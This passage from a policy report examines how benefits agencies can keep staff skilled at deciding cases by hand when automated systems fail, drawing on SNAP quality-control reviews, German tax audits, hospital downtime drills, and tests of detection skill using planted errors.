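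Workload is a more likely explanation for much of the problem. Before the 2016 reform, the federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, found that the offices handling employees' returns were at least as stretched as they had been earlier and that lawful enforcement was not assured. In Bavaria the number of returns grew from 4.7 million in 2017 to almost 5.3 million in 2020, and officials had over 8 million prompts to deal with. Examining a randomly selected case properly takes longer, and Bavaria's instructions let officials consider economy when deciding how far to investigate. None of the audits compared officials with more time to those with less, so the size of workload's effect is unknown.

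The auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate mainly blamed missing instructions. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) makes a similar criticism of the risk classes. Vague instructions made it easier to do little, but the auditors' later findings suggest that clearer ones would not have been enough. A national checklist for newly rented properties existed by 2024, but officials had used it for two of the 394 properties the auditors examined, not all of which were new rentals.

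A benefits agency could separate these explanations by randomly dividing adjudicators into three groups and giving one extra time for manual cases, another extra time and detailed instructions, and the third neither. If adjudicators given both still missed contradictions in the file, they would probably need retraining. If they did well, the agency would know that its staff had the skill but lacked the time or direction to use it.

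Whatever the cause, German officials got much less practice from the random cases than the 2% figure implies. An agency that reports only how many cases it sent to staff could have the same problem for years without noticing. It should also count how often staff contacted someone for more facts, and have a second official rework some of the cases. It also has to give staff enough time to work the cases properly.

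In North Rhine-Westphalia, special units in some tax offices examine the random cases, according to Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof. A national working group reported that these units work meticulously and make valuable suggestions for improving the filter. This is probably the best of the German arrangements for quality assurance, but, as with any small specialist unit, only a few staff practise the work. An agency that adopted it to preserve skill would need to rotate other staff through the units regularly.

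## Using existing benefit quality-control samples as practice

American benefit programs already check random cases, much as German tax offices are supposed to do with random returns. In food assistance, every state draws a random sample of cases each month and has staff investigate them in detail to estimate how often the state pays the wrong amount. An agency might hope to use this work as its unaided practice at little extra cost.

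The program is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). States run it under the supervision of the Food and Nutrition Service (FNS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA).

### How a SNAP review works

The state samples *active* and *negative* cases separately. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope and purpose* section distinguishes active cases, in which households receive benefits, from negative cases, in which the state denied, suspended or stopped benefits. FNS recommends starting at a random point on the list and taking every *k*th case. The state may not swap a difficult household for an easier one.

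Suppose the sample includes a parent with two children who received $400 for March. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review of active cases*, the reviewer first reads the case record, including the application and the worksheet used to calculate the benefit, and plans what to check. The reviewer then interviews the parent face to face, except in a few remote parts of Alaska. In the interview, the reviewer goes through everything that affects the benefit, including who lives in the household, looks at documents, and asks who else could confirm the facts.

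The reviewer then verifies what the parent reported. If the parent has no adequate document, the reviewer must get confirmation from someone else, such as an employer or a bank. If the payroll shows more hours than the parent reported, the reviewer has to contact the parent again, decide which figure is right and record the reasons. This is much like the fact-finding in the warehouse worker's unemployment claim.

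The reviewer then recalculates the benefit using a two-part test described in *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System* (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, 2023). Suppose the verified facts for March give $310, which is $90 less than the state paid. FNS ignores small errors, and the limit for fiscal year 2026 is $58 (Bauer and Schanzenbach, *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, 2026). Because $90 is over the limit, the reviewer also goes back to the month when the state last approved the household and corrects any mistakes made then. If the right amount at that point was $340, the state paid $60 too much by this second measure. The smaller difference, $60, counts as the payment error.

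Negative cases get a lighter check. The reviewer mainly reads the record, and the Code of Federal Regulations permits contact with the household only in certain instances.

Federal staff then re-review some of the state's cases. According to the *Federal monitoring* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, they work from the household's file and the state reviewer's records, and may phone the household or investigate in person. A state that disagrees with a federal finding can ask for arbitration within 20 days.

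FNS combines the two sets of findings with a formula, which it applies separately to overpayments and underpayments:

> estimated error per case = *y* + *b*(*X* − *x*)

Here *y* is the average error federal reviewers found in their subsample, *x* is the average the state found in the same cases, and *X* is the state's average for its whole sample. The slope *b* measures how closely federal findings follow the state's. Suppose federal reviewers found average overpayments of $30 where the state had found $25, the state's average for its whole sample was $27, and *b* is 0.9. The estimate is $31.80. With an average benefit of $350, that is an overpayment rate of 9.1%. FNS adds the underpayment rate to get the state's *payment error rate*.

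### A very small share of a large caseload

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sampling* section requires a state with at least 60,000 participating households a month to review 2,400 active cases a year. The state may review only 1,020 if it agrees not to use the sample's size to challenge the resulting error rate. The corresponding minimums for negative cases in a large state are 800 and 680. The federal subsample for the largest caseloads is 400 active cases, whichever option the state chooses.

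A hypothetical state that approves each of its million participating households once a year would make about as many decisions as the agency in the earlier calculation.

| | Smaller sample | Larger sample |
|---|---:|---:|
| Active cases the state reviews in a year | 1,020 | 2,400 |
| Share of a million decisions | 0.10% | 0.24% |
| Active cases federal staff re-review | 400 | 400 |
| Share of a million decisions | 0.04% | 0.04% |

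The manual share needed, by the earlier calculation, was about 2.3%, roughly ten times the larger sample. If the state renewed its approvals every six months, it would make twice as many decisions and the shares would halve. The minimum also stops rising at 60,000 households, so the largest states review the smallest fraction of their cases. This cap is reasonable for estimating an error rate, because the estimate's precision depends mainly on the number of cases sampled, but it makes the sample a poor source of practice for a large workforce.

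Each review does take a long time. USDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates the state's work on an active case as follows:

| Step | Hours |
|---|---:|
| Reading the case record | 3.0 |
| Field investigation | 3.5 |
| Interviewing the household | 0.5 |
| Identifying differences from the original decision | 0.9 |
| Analyzing the error | 0.5 |
| Total | 8.4 |

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service estimates that coding the results on a second form takes about another hour, bringing the total to about 9.5 hours per case. These are official estimates of the paperwork burden, not timings of actual reviews. At 1,500 working hours a year per person, reviewing the 46,418 active cases that USDA expects states to review would take only about 290 full-time staff nationwide. The hypothetical state would need six or seven for the smaller sample and about 15 for the larger one.

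### Unemployment insurance and Medicaid

Unemployment insurance has a similar program, Benefit Accuracy Measurement. State investigators take random samples of paid and denied claims and check the facts with claimants, employers and others. The long-standing federal minimum is 480 paid claims a year in most states and 360 in the ten with the smallest workloads. Each state also reviews 150 denials of each of three kinds, one of which concerns how the worker left the job. For most states, that makes 930 reviews a year, which would be about 0.19% of decisions in a state that made 500,000. Only the 150 denials based on how the worker left the job are certain to involve the kind of question in the warehouse worker's claim.

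Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, offers state caseworkers even less practice. Its main federal check, Payment Error Rate Measurement, covers each state once every three years, and federal contractors do the reviews. States also review samples of their own eligibility decisions. The West Virginia Office of Inspector General's *November 2025 Report* (2025) counts 38 active and 40 negative reviews that month for Medicaid and the related children's program, compared with 62 active and 80 negative for SNAP.

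### What a reviewer practices

A SNAP reviewer regularly does most of the tasks that ranked highest for a claims office. Few other jobs in a heavily automated agency would involve so many of them.

However, a review is weaker practice than processing a case unaided because the reviewer starts from a record that contains the original decision. When the automated system made that decision, the reviewer knows its answer before contacting anyone. Having to verify every element of the case limits the harm, but the reviewer may still look less hard at facts the system accepted.

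Reviewers also work more slowly than caseworkers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Performance Reporting System*, a state has at least 115 days after the end of the sample month to report a case. Caseworkers normally have 30 days to process an application, or seven if it is urgent. At 9.5 hours a case, a full-time reviewer would complete about 158 cases a year, whereas the earlier calculation assumed that staff could decide 750 during an interruption. Reviewers moved to live claims would have to learn to stop investigating sooner.

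Reviewers also work with older facts than caseworkers do. Some states don't ask for proof of rent when they approve an application unless the figure looks questionable, but reviewers must always verify it. USDA Food and Nutrition Service notes that households may be skeptical of such requests and may not have kept the document. Reviewers therefore practice reconstructing a household's past circumstances, which is only part of what a caseworker needs to be able to do. Reviewers also don't write the notice that tells an applicant about a decision.

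The largest gap in the practice these samples provide is in denials, because reviewers of negative cases mostly read the file and seldom have to find evidence that a denial was wrong. Wrongful denials also don't count toward the payment error rate, as Bauer and Schanzenbach point out, so states have less financial reason to get better at detecting them.

Quality-control work therefore probably preserves fact-finding and judgment well but speed much less well. No known study has tested whether reviewers could return to ordinary casework more easily than colleagues who supervise an automated system.

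### How many caseworkers could take turns

A small group of dedicated reviewers usually does this work. If ordinary caseworkers took turns instead, the number who could stay in practice would depend on how many cases each one needs. The table assumes that caseworkers do every active review in the hypothetical state.

| Practice for each person | Smaller sample | Larger sample |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 reviews a year | 10 people | 24 people |
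| 49 reviews a year, the rate in the sample practice minimum | 21 people | 49 people |
| 21 reviews a year, or about 200 hours | 48 people | 114 people |

The first row uses the number of cases assumed in the earlier calculation, and at that number the sample would support at most about a tenth of the 234 people the agency needed. The third row gives each person the same hours of practice as 100 ordinary cases would. The first row is the fairer comparison if people learn mainly from making many separate decisions, and the third if they learn mainly from time spent investigating. Even the most favorable figure in the table, 114, is less than half of 234.

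These figures are also too high in practice. Some households can't be found or won't cooperate. In November 2025 West Virginia reported 22 active reviews that were incomplete because the recipient or a third party failed or refused to cooperate. A state would also need to keep some experienced reviewers to teach the newcomers, and those reviewers would use up part of the sample.

Federal rules are a more basic obstacle. Reviewers must have no prior knowledge of the household or the decision, and must withdraw if they took part in the decision, discussed it with someone who did, or know the people involved. A large state could usually meet this requirement by giving caseworkers cases from distant offices. But the Code of Federal Regulations also bars local office staff from doing quality-control reviews unless FNS approves an exception, so a state could not simply add its caseworkers to the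 roster of reviewers.

The agency might have a better chance of approval if it lent a few caseworkers to the review unit full time for several months. They would report to the unit's manager, review no cases from their home office and learn from experienced colleagues. If five of the 15 posts went to caseworkers on six-month loans, ten people a year would get the experience, which is still far fewer than the agency needs.

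### Why independence matters

States have a strong incentive to report low error rates, and some have acted on it. In a 2015 audit, the USDA Office of Inspector General visited eight states and found that all of them had used consultants or error review committees to reduce the errors they reported. The committees were supposed to study finished cases and suggest improvements, but in seven states they, or a similar process, reviewed individual errors before the state sent its results to the Food and Nutrition Service.

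In one case the auditors describe, a reviewer found that a household had received too much because it had underreported its income to the caseworker. The reviewer then worked with the recipient to find unreported prescription costs, which reduced the error. FNS policy prohibits searching for new information to offset an error. In two states, the auditors found 23 such attempts in 103 cases, and 13 of them succeeded. Reviewers also commonly collected extra pay slips, hoping that averaging income over a longer period would bring it closer to the original figure.

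In seven of the states, reported error rates fell by an average of 55% from the year before the state hired a consultant to the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%. FNS objected that the audit had not documented other possible causes. The auditors replied that they had found no evidence that training, better computer systems or wider data matching explained the immediate drops. Adjusting for the national trend reduced the average fall to 52%. States may have hired consultants after an unusually bad year, in which case some improvement would have followed anyway. But the contracts and case notes show directly that consultants taught reviewers to keep errors from being counted.

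FNS then examined all 53 state agencies, including those of the District of Columbia and two territories, and found data integrity problems in 42. As a result, it could not calculate national error rates for fiscal years 2015 and 2016. Between 2017 and 2021, eight states settled federal allegations that they had biased their reviews. FNS has since tightened its procedures and says it has regained confidence in the data.

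Caseworkers who took turns reviewing each other's decisions would know that every error they found might embarrass a colleague who might later review them. Their supervisors would want a low error rate. FNS found managers pressing even dedicated reviewers to conclude that the original decision was correct. In 2023 it proposed that reviewers not share an immediate supervisor or director with the staff who decide cases, but the regulations in force in July 2026 did not include this requirement.

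Biased reviewing is also bad practice for an interruption, because a reviewer who looks for evidence to support the original answer learns to defend the system's decisions.

The inspector general preferred to have FNS or an unaffiliated third party do all the reviewing, if the benefits justified the cost. In 1987, an expert panel had recommended giving the whole task to the federal government. Taking the reviews away from the states would protect the measurement best, but state reviewers would lose the practice they now get. An agency can't rely on the sample to preserve skill if the most obvious way to improve the sample is to have someone other than its staff do the reviewing.

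### The cost of a mistake after the 2025 law

Reviews will soon have much larger financial consequences. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, passed in July 2025, requires states to pay part of SNAP benefits from October 2027 if their error rates are too high. Until then, the federal government pays the full cost of benefits. Bauer and Schanzenbach set out the tiers:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
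|---|---:|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

States with rates of 13.33% or more get a temporary exemption. For the first year, a state can choose between its rates for fiscal years 2025 and 2026. After that, the rate from three years earlier determines what it pays, so a state will pay in fiscal year 2029 for errors found in fiscal year 2026.

The rates are imprecise even when reviewers make no mistakes. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that the typical 95% confidence interval is about 4.4 percentage points wide, more than twice the width of the middle tiers. A state near a boundary could therefore owe a large sum because of chance in which cases were sampled. Their analysis opposes the law, but it uses USDA's published margins of error.

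Less practiced reviewers could make this worse in at least two ways. They might misjudge more cases. The federal re-review would catch some of these mistakes, and because federal findings largely set the official rate, a state whose reviewers overlooked errors evenly would gain little. But if their mistakes were erratic, state findings would predict federal ones less well, so the slope *b* in the formula would fall and the state's other reviews would contribute less to the estimate.

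They might also finish fewer cases. If a state completes less than 98% of its required sample, FNS raises each part of its error rate by

> 2 × (1 − *C*) × *S*

where *C* is the fraction of the sample completed and *S* is the standard error, a measure of the estimate's imprecision. Suppose a state has an error rate of 5.85% and completes 90% of its sample, with standard errors of 1 percentage point for overpayments and 0.3 for underpayments. The adjustments are 0.20 and 0.06 points, which bring the rate to 6.11%. If the state issued $2 billion in benefits a year, crossing the 6% line would cost it $100 million.

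Few program directors would take that risk to give caseworkers practice. They are more likely to reserve the reviews for their most experienced people. But the law gives states a reason to train caseworkers better. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* lists extra staff, training and technology among the ways to reduce errors. Caseworkers who spent six months finding out why payments go wrong might make fewer mistakes afterward, although nobody appears to have measured this.

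Congress may still postpone the charge. Bauer and Schanzenbach report that Senator John Boozman proposed a one-year delay in this year's farm bill. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, Turman argued on December 2, 2026, in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, that Congress should reject a delay. The next day, the National Governors Association announced a joint letter with eight other state and local organizations in *NGA Letter on SNAP Payment Error Rate Penalties* (2026). A delay would only postpone the pressure on reviewers.

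### What happened during the 2025 shutdown

The federal government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025 tested whether reviews would continue when an agency was under strain. The American Public Human Services Association, which represents state and local human services agencies, asked USDA in its *Request for Adjustment to FY 2025 SNAP Quality Control Sample* (2025) to remove all October and November cases from the sample and reduce its size accordingly.

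The association had good reasons to doubt the figures. Over a few days in early November, states received instructions to prepare for no benefits, then for payments based on 50% of the usual maximum, then 65%, and finally for full benefits. Some households received up to three payments for the month. Some states used manual workarounds because changing their systems would have taken weeks. Households didn't know whether they would be paid, which made interviews and documents harder to obtain.

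USDA kept November in SNAP quality control. In a February 27 memo, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control (QC) Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2026), USDA's Food and Nutrition Service allowed reviewers to disregard errors caused by using the reduced maximum amounts, but told states to keep sampling and reviewing everything else under normal procedures. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* includes findings for both months.

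The reviews therefore survived the shutdown, but mainly because states could not cancel them on their own. An agency could cancel a practice program it ran for itself. The manual workarounds also show that a disruption can create work that ordinary reviews don't prepare anyone for, such as calculating part of a month's benefit under rules that change overnight.

### Practicing on finished reviews

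A state could get more practice from the sample by reusing each case after the official review. Once the state has sent its findings to FNS, it can study the case to improve future decisions. It could then give a caseworker a copy of the file without the original benefit amount or the reviewer's conclusions. The caseworker would say what evidence was missing, see what the reviewer had obtained, and then decide the case.

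Quality-control files are better for practice than most old cases because a reviewer has already verified the facts with the household and third parties. In up to 400 active cases a year, a federal reviewer has also checked the findings. Caseworkers could compare their answers with these findings, which are more reliable than the automated system's decision. The exercise also could not bias the official error rate, because the state would already have submitted the findings used to calculate it.

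Several people can work the same file, so a sample of 1,020 would be enough for each of the hypothetical agency's 234 people to work 20 files a year. Each file would be used four or five times. Working a file would take 4.4 hours, based on USDA's hours for everything except the interview, field investigation and coding. That comes to about 20,600 hours a year, or the work of 14 full-time staff.

Like other old files, these would not replace live cases. The agency would also have to protect households' personal information and retire files when the rules changed. But it could start using the files without asking FNS to let caseworkers take part in the official review.

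## Rotation, drills and tests of unaided skill

Once an office has chosen its manual cases and gathered some finished files, it has to free staff from other duties to work on them. It also needs to find out whether it could run for a day without the automated system, and whether the practice maintains staff's skills.

### How long a spell by hand should last

The 234 people in the earlier calculation each decide 100 claims a year by hand, which takes about seven weeks of full-time work. They could do two claims a week all year, but under rotation they would instead join a casework team for one or more spells.

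Processing two claims a week by hand leaves no long gaps in practice, but a supervisor can easily drop them when the office is busy. A spell on another team is harder to cancel, but people forget between spells. The table shows how much skill staff would lose if they finished each spell with full skill and then lost 2% of what remained every week, a rate chosen only for illustration.

| Spells a year | Length of each | Gap between spells | Skill left at the end of the gap |
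|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7 weeks | 45 weeks | 40% |
| 2 | 3.5 weeks | 22.5 weeks | 63% |
| 4 | 1.7 weeks | 11 weeks | 80% |

Four short spells give the best result in the calculation, but it leaves out the days an adjudicator needs to settle in. Employers can also take weeks to reply on disputed claims, so an adjudicator on a spell of under two weeks would send out questions and leave before the answers arrived. Two spells of three or four weeks seem a reasonable start, provided staff keep their unfinished claims and decide them after the spell ends.

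Research offers little guidance on how often staff should return to processing cases by hand. *Competence retention in safety-critical professions* (Vlasblom and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 40 studies of how people retain skills in jobs where mistakes are dangerous, 39 of them in medicine. It found that practice and refresher training helped, but that more research was needed to find the best interval between refreshers. Beginners who did not practice after their first training lost skill faster than those who did, which is a reason to bring recruits back to casework more often than veterans.

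The agency should also stagger the spells so that about 31 of the 234 are on the casework team at any time. If everyone went in January, an interruption in December would come when all of them were most out of practice.

### Who goes, and how they return

If managers choose who rotates, they will probably send volunteers or whoever they can spare. The agency should therefore draw up the roster centrally from the fallback list, which should include other staff as well as adjudicators.

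Team leaders, trainers and the officials who authorize payments also need their own periods of processing cases by hand. Gan and Gan illustrate why with an example from academic publishing. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose by 60%. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help reach decisions, rose by only 32%. Each area chair therefore had more papers to handle, although the conference had plenty of reviewers. A benefits office could similarly have 234 practiced adjudicators but no team leader who has settled a disputed claim in years.

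People returning after a long gap need supervision, such as the 40 hours in the sample practice minimum. A returning adjudicator might spend the first day on changes in the law, then practice on several closed files with immediate feedback, and finally decide live claims, with a colleague reading each decision before it goes out.

It would be better to end supervision when the adjudicator's work is good enough than after a fixed number of hours. Suppose the office requires ten decisions in a row without a serious error. An adjudicator who makes a serious error in 5% of decisions has a 60% chance of passing on the first attempt, and one who makes them in 20% has an 11% chance. If the office requires 20 in a row, the chances fall to 36% and 1%. The longer run stops nearly all the weak adjudicators from passing on the first attempt, but it also stops most of the good ones, whose supervisors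 must then keep checking their work. The office might require ten for ordinary claims and 20 for disputed ones, where a wrong denial does more harm.

### What hospitals have learned from switching off

Hospitals have more experience than benefits agencies of practicing without their computers. Most now depend on electronic health records (EHRs), which become unavailable during upgrades, power failures and cyberattacks. Sittig, who has studied hospitals' backup plans, explains in *EHR failures can be dangerous without having a contingency plan* why returning to paper is hard. Hospitals paid for the new systems partly by getting rid of fax machines and the runners who carried medication orders to the pharmacy. In his own hospital, at least a third of the nurses had never worked without a computer system.

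*What Goes Up, Must Come Down* (2023) describes the drills in a Sydney health district with four hospitals and 14,000 staff. Each hospital tests three or more randomly selected units at least every six months. The assessor picks staff at random and asks them to find the kit of paper forms, log in to a backup computer that holds the last seven days of patient data, look up a patient's medications and print the list. Staff also check the backup computers daily, and about once a week they found one somewhere in the district that had failed to update.

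In 2022 the district had to turn off its electronic records for about eight hours for an upgrade, and used the outage to test the whole procedure. Staff gave roughly 2,700 medications, an estimate based on a similar night, and admitted 30 patients. Nobody reported a major incident, and teams of doctors and pharmacists finished updating the records within six hours. The district still found 24 things to improve. Of 83 staff who answered a survey, 51% had not known about the online instructions for working without the system, and 27% had not felt supported.

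This result is encouraging, but the conditions were favorable. A committee had been planning the night since March, the hospitals had brought in extra staff, and the district chose a Friday evening because it expected fewer patients and medication orders. The people who designed the procedure also evaluated it. An unplanned failure is likely to go worse. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes a London intensive care unit that lost its records for eight hours without warning. The unit had a plan and switched to paper successfully, but the hospital as a whole had no plan, which delayed finding out whether the network or the main server had failed.

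### Planning a day without the system

A benefits office could run its first exercise with 20 people drawn at random from the fallback list. The rest of the office would work normally, so that urgent claims do not wait. The 20 would lose access to the automated system and to anything that runs on the same platform, and would receive a random batch of that day's claims. The organizers would check the following:

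| What must still work | How to check it on the day |
|---|---|
| The decision to switch | An official with the authority to stop using the system does so, and every team hears about it |
| Forms | Staff find the current offline versions and issue a complete notice, including how to appeal |
| Rule manuals | Staff decide a claim affected by the latest change in the law |
| Data access | Staff obtain wage records another way and note how old they are |
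| Payment authority | An official releases a real payment without the system |
| Enough people | Managers contact everyone on the fallback list and count who could start that day |
| Catching up | Staff enter the day's decisions in the system afterward and look for duplicate payments |

An office can have every item on the list but not enough of each. In a 2015 survey of 400 American hospitals, all those that answered said they supplied paper forms, but only 77% had enough for eight hours, according to *Hospitals Largely Reported Addressing Requirements for EHR Contingency Plans* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2016). A fifth of the hospitals with unplanned failures in the previous year had one that lasted more than eight hours. An agency withdrawing a faulty system might need forms and current wage data for months.

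The organizers should also time the work. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* reports such timings for a 90-minute shutdown in which staff used an emergency system to issue 22 prescriptions. A nurse took about eight minutes on average to confirm each one, and the whole process took just under 19 minutes. In the benefits office, 20 people working six hours each should decide 60 claims at two hours a claim. If they decide only 40, each claim is taking three hours, and the 200 practiced staff in the earlier calculation could handle 10% of the flow instead of 15%. Some of the extra time would go to looking for forms and passwords, so the office should repeat the exercise before changing its plans.

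A manual share can't reveal most of these problems, because the rest of the agency runs normally while staff work the manual cases. An agency could decide 23,400 claims by hand every year and never notice that only two people know how to release a payment without the system. But a one-day drill gives each participant about three claims, too few to maintain anyone's skill or to judge it. It also can't reproduce the tiredness and growing backlog of a third month.

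The closest test of this kind in a benefits program comes from disasters. USDA (2023) studied five occasions when American states ran a special food-assistance program after a hurricane, tornado or wildfire. Oregon had not used the program for more than ten years before the 2020 fires. Learning from a more experienced state greatly helped Oregon plan, though Oregon had to serve only 168 households. In Louisiana, frontline workers asked policy staff questions in group chats during the operation. A benefits office could include both kinds of help in its drill, by giving workers a way to question its policy experts and by calling the agency it would ask for help. If that agency has automated the same work, its staff may be just as out of practice.

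Full-day exercises are expensive, so an office might hold one a year and do quick checks like Sydney's in between. It can also schedule practice around planned maintenance. *Electronic health record downtime responses* (Bulson and Brower, 2024) describes a health system in the American Midwest that rehearses part of its downtime procedure every quarter before a scheduled upgrade and uses the data it collects to decide what staff need to learn. One hospital told the HHS Office of Inspector General that it avoided drills because shutting down its records unnecessarily would put patients at risk. Drills are less risky for a benefits office because most claims can wait a day.

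### Practicing on closed cases

Practising on closed cases costs less than practising on live ones and can't harm a claimant, so an agency will want to know how much live practice it could replace. The strongest evidence comes from medical training. *Does Simulation-based Medical Education with Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results* (McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues, 2011) pooled 14 studies with 633 medical students and doctors in training. All 14 combined simulation with *deliberate practice*, in which learners repeat a well-defined task at a suitable level of difficulty, with accurate measurement and feedback, often until they reach a set standard.

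Every study favored simulation. The average effect was very large, a correlation of 0.71, or a difference of about two standard deviations between groups. However, four of the studies compared learners only with their own scores before the training, so they can't show that simulation is better than ordinary clinical experience. The other ten compared simulation with ordinary clinical experience, and six of them were randomized trials.

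The larger problem for a benefits office is that most of the studies taught physical procedures, such as stitching through a keyhole incision or inserting a catheter. McGaghie and colleagues note that their analysis does not cover medical decision-making or judgment under pressure, and that nobody knew whether the method suits those skills. The studies also concern people acquiring a skill, whereas an agency mostly wants to maintain one. Vlasblom and colleagues found too little research on how well people retain complex skills outside medicine to fill that gap.

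In an experiment closer to casework, researchers at Oregon Health and Science University built detailed records of simulated intensive-care patients to see whether clinicians would spot safety problems in them. The average participant found only a fraction, and more senior clinicians did no better than junior ones. *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues* reports that participants improved after working through a case with an immediate debriefing. Looking for a dangerous trend in a patient's chart is fairly similar to looking for a contradiction in a claim file, so this result is probably the best reason to expect practice on closed cases to help adjudicators.

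There is little evidence on replacing real work with simulation, but it is favorable. *The Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Versus Patient‐Based Clinical Education in Nursing*, a meta-analysis, includes three studies that varied the amount of simulation across whole courses. In two, students with more simulation did about as well as those with less on measures such as the licensing exam, and in the third they did better. These students had teachers around them, so the results may not apply to experienced staff trying to stay in practice.

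An agency could find out whether closed cases can replace some live ones by randomly assigning half the adjudicators on its fallback list to 100 live claims a year and the other half to 50 live claims and 50 closed ones. If the two groups scored equally well on an unaided test after a year or two, the agency could safely use closed cases for more of the practice. As in the medical studies, adjudicators should get feedback straight after each closed case and more cases of the kind they got wrong. Giving them old claims to read would be much cheaper, but it would have none of the features that made the training work.

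### Testing with planted errors

Gan and Gan propose a test that measures unaided skill directly. They write about people who check work for errors, but an agency can adapt their method to the skill that ranked highest for a claims office, which is noticing what is missing or contradictory in the file.

The agency first defines the fault it wants staff to catch, such as a payroll record that conflicts with the claimant's account of when the job ended. It then assembles new files and has independent experts agree on the right answer to each. Because naturally occurring faults may be too rare to test staff on, it plants some in files the experts have verified as sound. Staff judge some files with the automated system's output and others without it.

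The agency measures each adjudicator's *hit rate*, the share of faulty files in which the adjudicator spots the fault, and *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound files the adjudicator wrongly treats as faulty. If it measured only the hit rate, an adjudicator who objected to every file would get a perfect score. In a real office, that person would send claimants many needless requests for documents.

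A measure called *d-prime* combines the two rates:

> *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(90%) is about 1.28 and *z*(5%) is −1.645. An adjudicator who flags files at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates and scores 0.

Suppose one adjudicator flags 80% of faulty files and 30% of sound ones, while another flags 60% of faulty files and 5% of sound ones. The first has a *d′* of 1.37 and the second 1.90. The second is better at telling faulty files from sound ones, and the first catches more faults only because they flag files more readily.

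In Gan and Gan's example, staff working without the system detect 50% of errors with 5% false alarms, which gives a *d′* of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. To detect 90% at the same false-alarm rate, they would need a *d′* of 2.926. Skill in the model is proportional to the square of *d′*, so after subtracting the 0.25 that untrained people would score, the staff have 2.46 units of skill and need 8.31, more than three times as much.

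An agency that can't train people to that level can instead have them flag files more readily. If the same staff accepted false alarms on 20% of error-free files during an interruption, they would catch 79% of the errors instead of 50%. More claimants would wait while someone rechecked a file that had no errors. The agency should decide before an interruption begins whether catching more errors justifies those delays, based on how the errors affect people.

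Testing the same people with the system shows how much they depend on it. In the example, they catch 91% of errors with its help, and the square of *d′* rises by 6.25, from 2.71 to 8.96. The agency can also test the system alone on the same files. If the system's squared *d′* is well above 6.25, staff are not making full use of it, perhaps because they find the same faults or because they defer to it when they should rely on their own evidence. Repeating the system's test on recent claims can reveal whether it has become worse.

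### How many files a test needs

With 100 faulty files and 100 sound ones, the standard error of *d′* in this example is about 0.25. A person who scores 1.645 could plausibly have a true value between about 1.16 and 2.13, which at 5% false alarms means catching between 31% and 69% of faults. Adding 300 sound files reduces the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms being rare.

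A test of 200 files can distinguish staff who catch half of the faults from staff who catch nine in ten. It can't rank two similar adjudicators or show that someone has lost a little skill since last year. If staff lost 15% of their skill, the *d′* of 1.645 would fall to about 1.53, well within the margin of error. Two hundred files are also too many for one person, because at 15 minutes each they would take 50 hours.

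The agency can get a more precise result by combining people's answers. If each of the 234 people on the list judged ten faulty and ten sound files, drawn from a large pool so that few saw the same ones, the standard error for the group would be about 0.05. This would take each person five hours. Even then, a single 15% loss would be hard to detect reliably, but the agency would almost certainly notice a second loss of the same size, which would bring *d′* down to 1.42. Twenty files provide little information about any one adjudicator, so the agency should use the group result to adjust the program and rely on supervised live work to decide who stays on the list.

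Repeated tests also help the agency estimate how fast skill fades, which it needs to know to calculate its reserve. Gan and Gan suggest comparing each score with the person's previous score and with records of the practice and training in between. Random error in the earlier score makes skill appear to fade faster than it does. To correct for this, they suggest scoring two halves of the files separately and using one half to adjust for random error in the other.

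A test with planted errors measures only whether staff catch the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant, however many files it includes. If the automated system failed because of an unusual type of claim, staff would have to process the kind of claim the test had left out. The agency can reduce this problem by including recent claims that the system mishandled and claims under newly amended rules. The test also does not measure speed, which the drill does, or the ability to question an employer.

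### Signs that a program exists only on paper

The most common sign is probably a written plan that nobody has tested. Of the hospitals the HHS Office of Inspector General surveyed, 95% had a plan in case they lost their records and 81% said they trained and tested staff on it, but only 45% had run exercises to see whether it worked. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, so the real ones may have been lower.

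A second warning sign is a record of hours without test results. German tax offices could show that they had selected the required random returns, although officials had barely examined many of them. An auditor should ask for the group's scores over several years and a sample of the files on which they are based. If everyone passes every time, the test is probably too easy.

An auditor can also compare the rosters with the fallback list and ask when each person last decided a disputed claim. If the same dozen enthusiasts volunteer for every spell and drill, their good results are no evidence of how well the other 222 people on the list would perform.

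Managers can also make a drill so easy that nobody could fail it, by announcing the date weeks ahead, picking a quiet Friday and handing out simple claims. Sydney had good reason to choose a quiet night, because its staff were treating real patients. But a benefits office that always drills this way learns only how it performs under easy conditions. The drill should include about the same share of disputed claims as the office normally receives, and the office should stop announcing the date after the first exercise or two. The auditor should also check the access logs in case someone turned the system back on during the drill.

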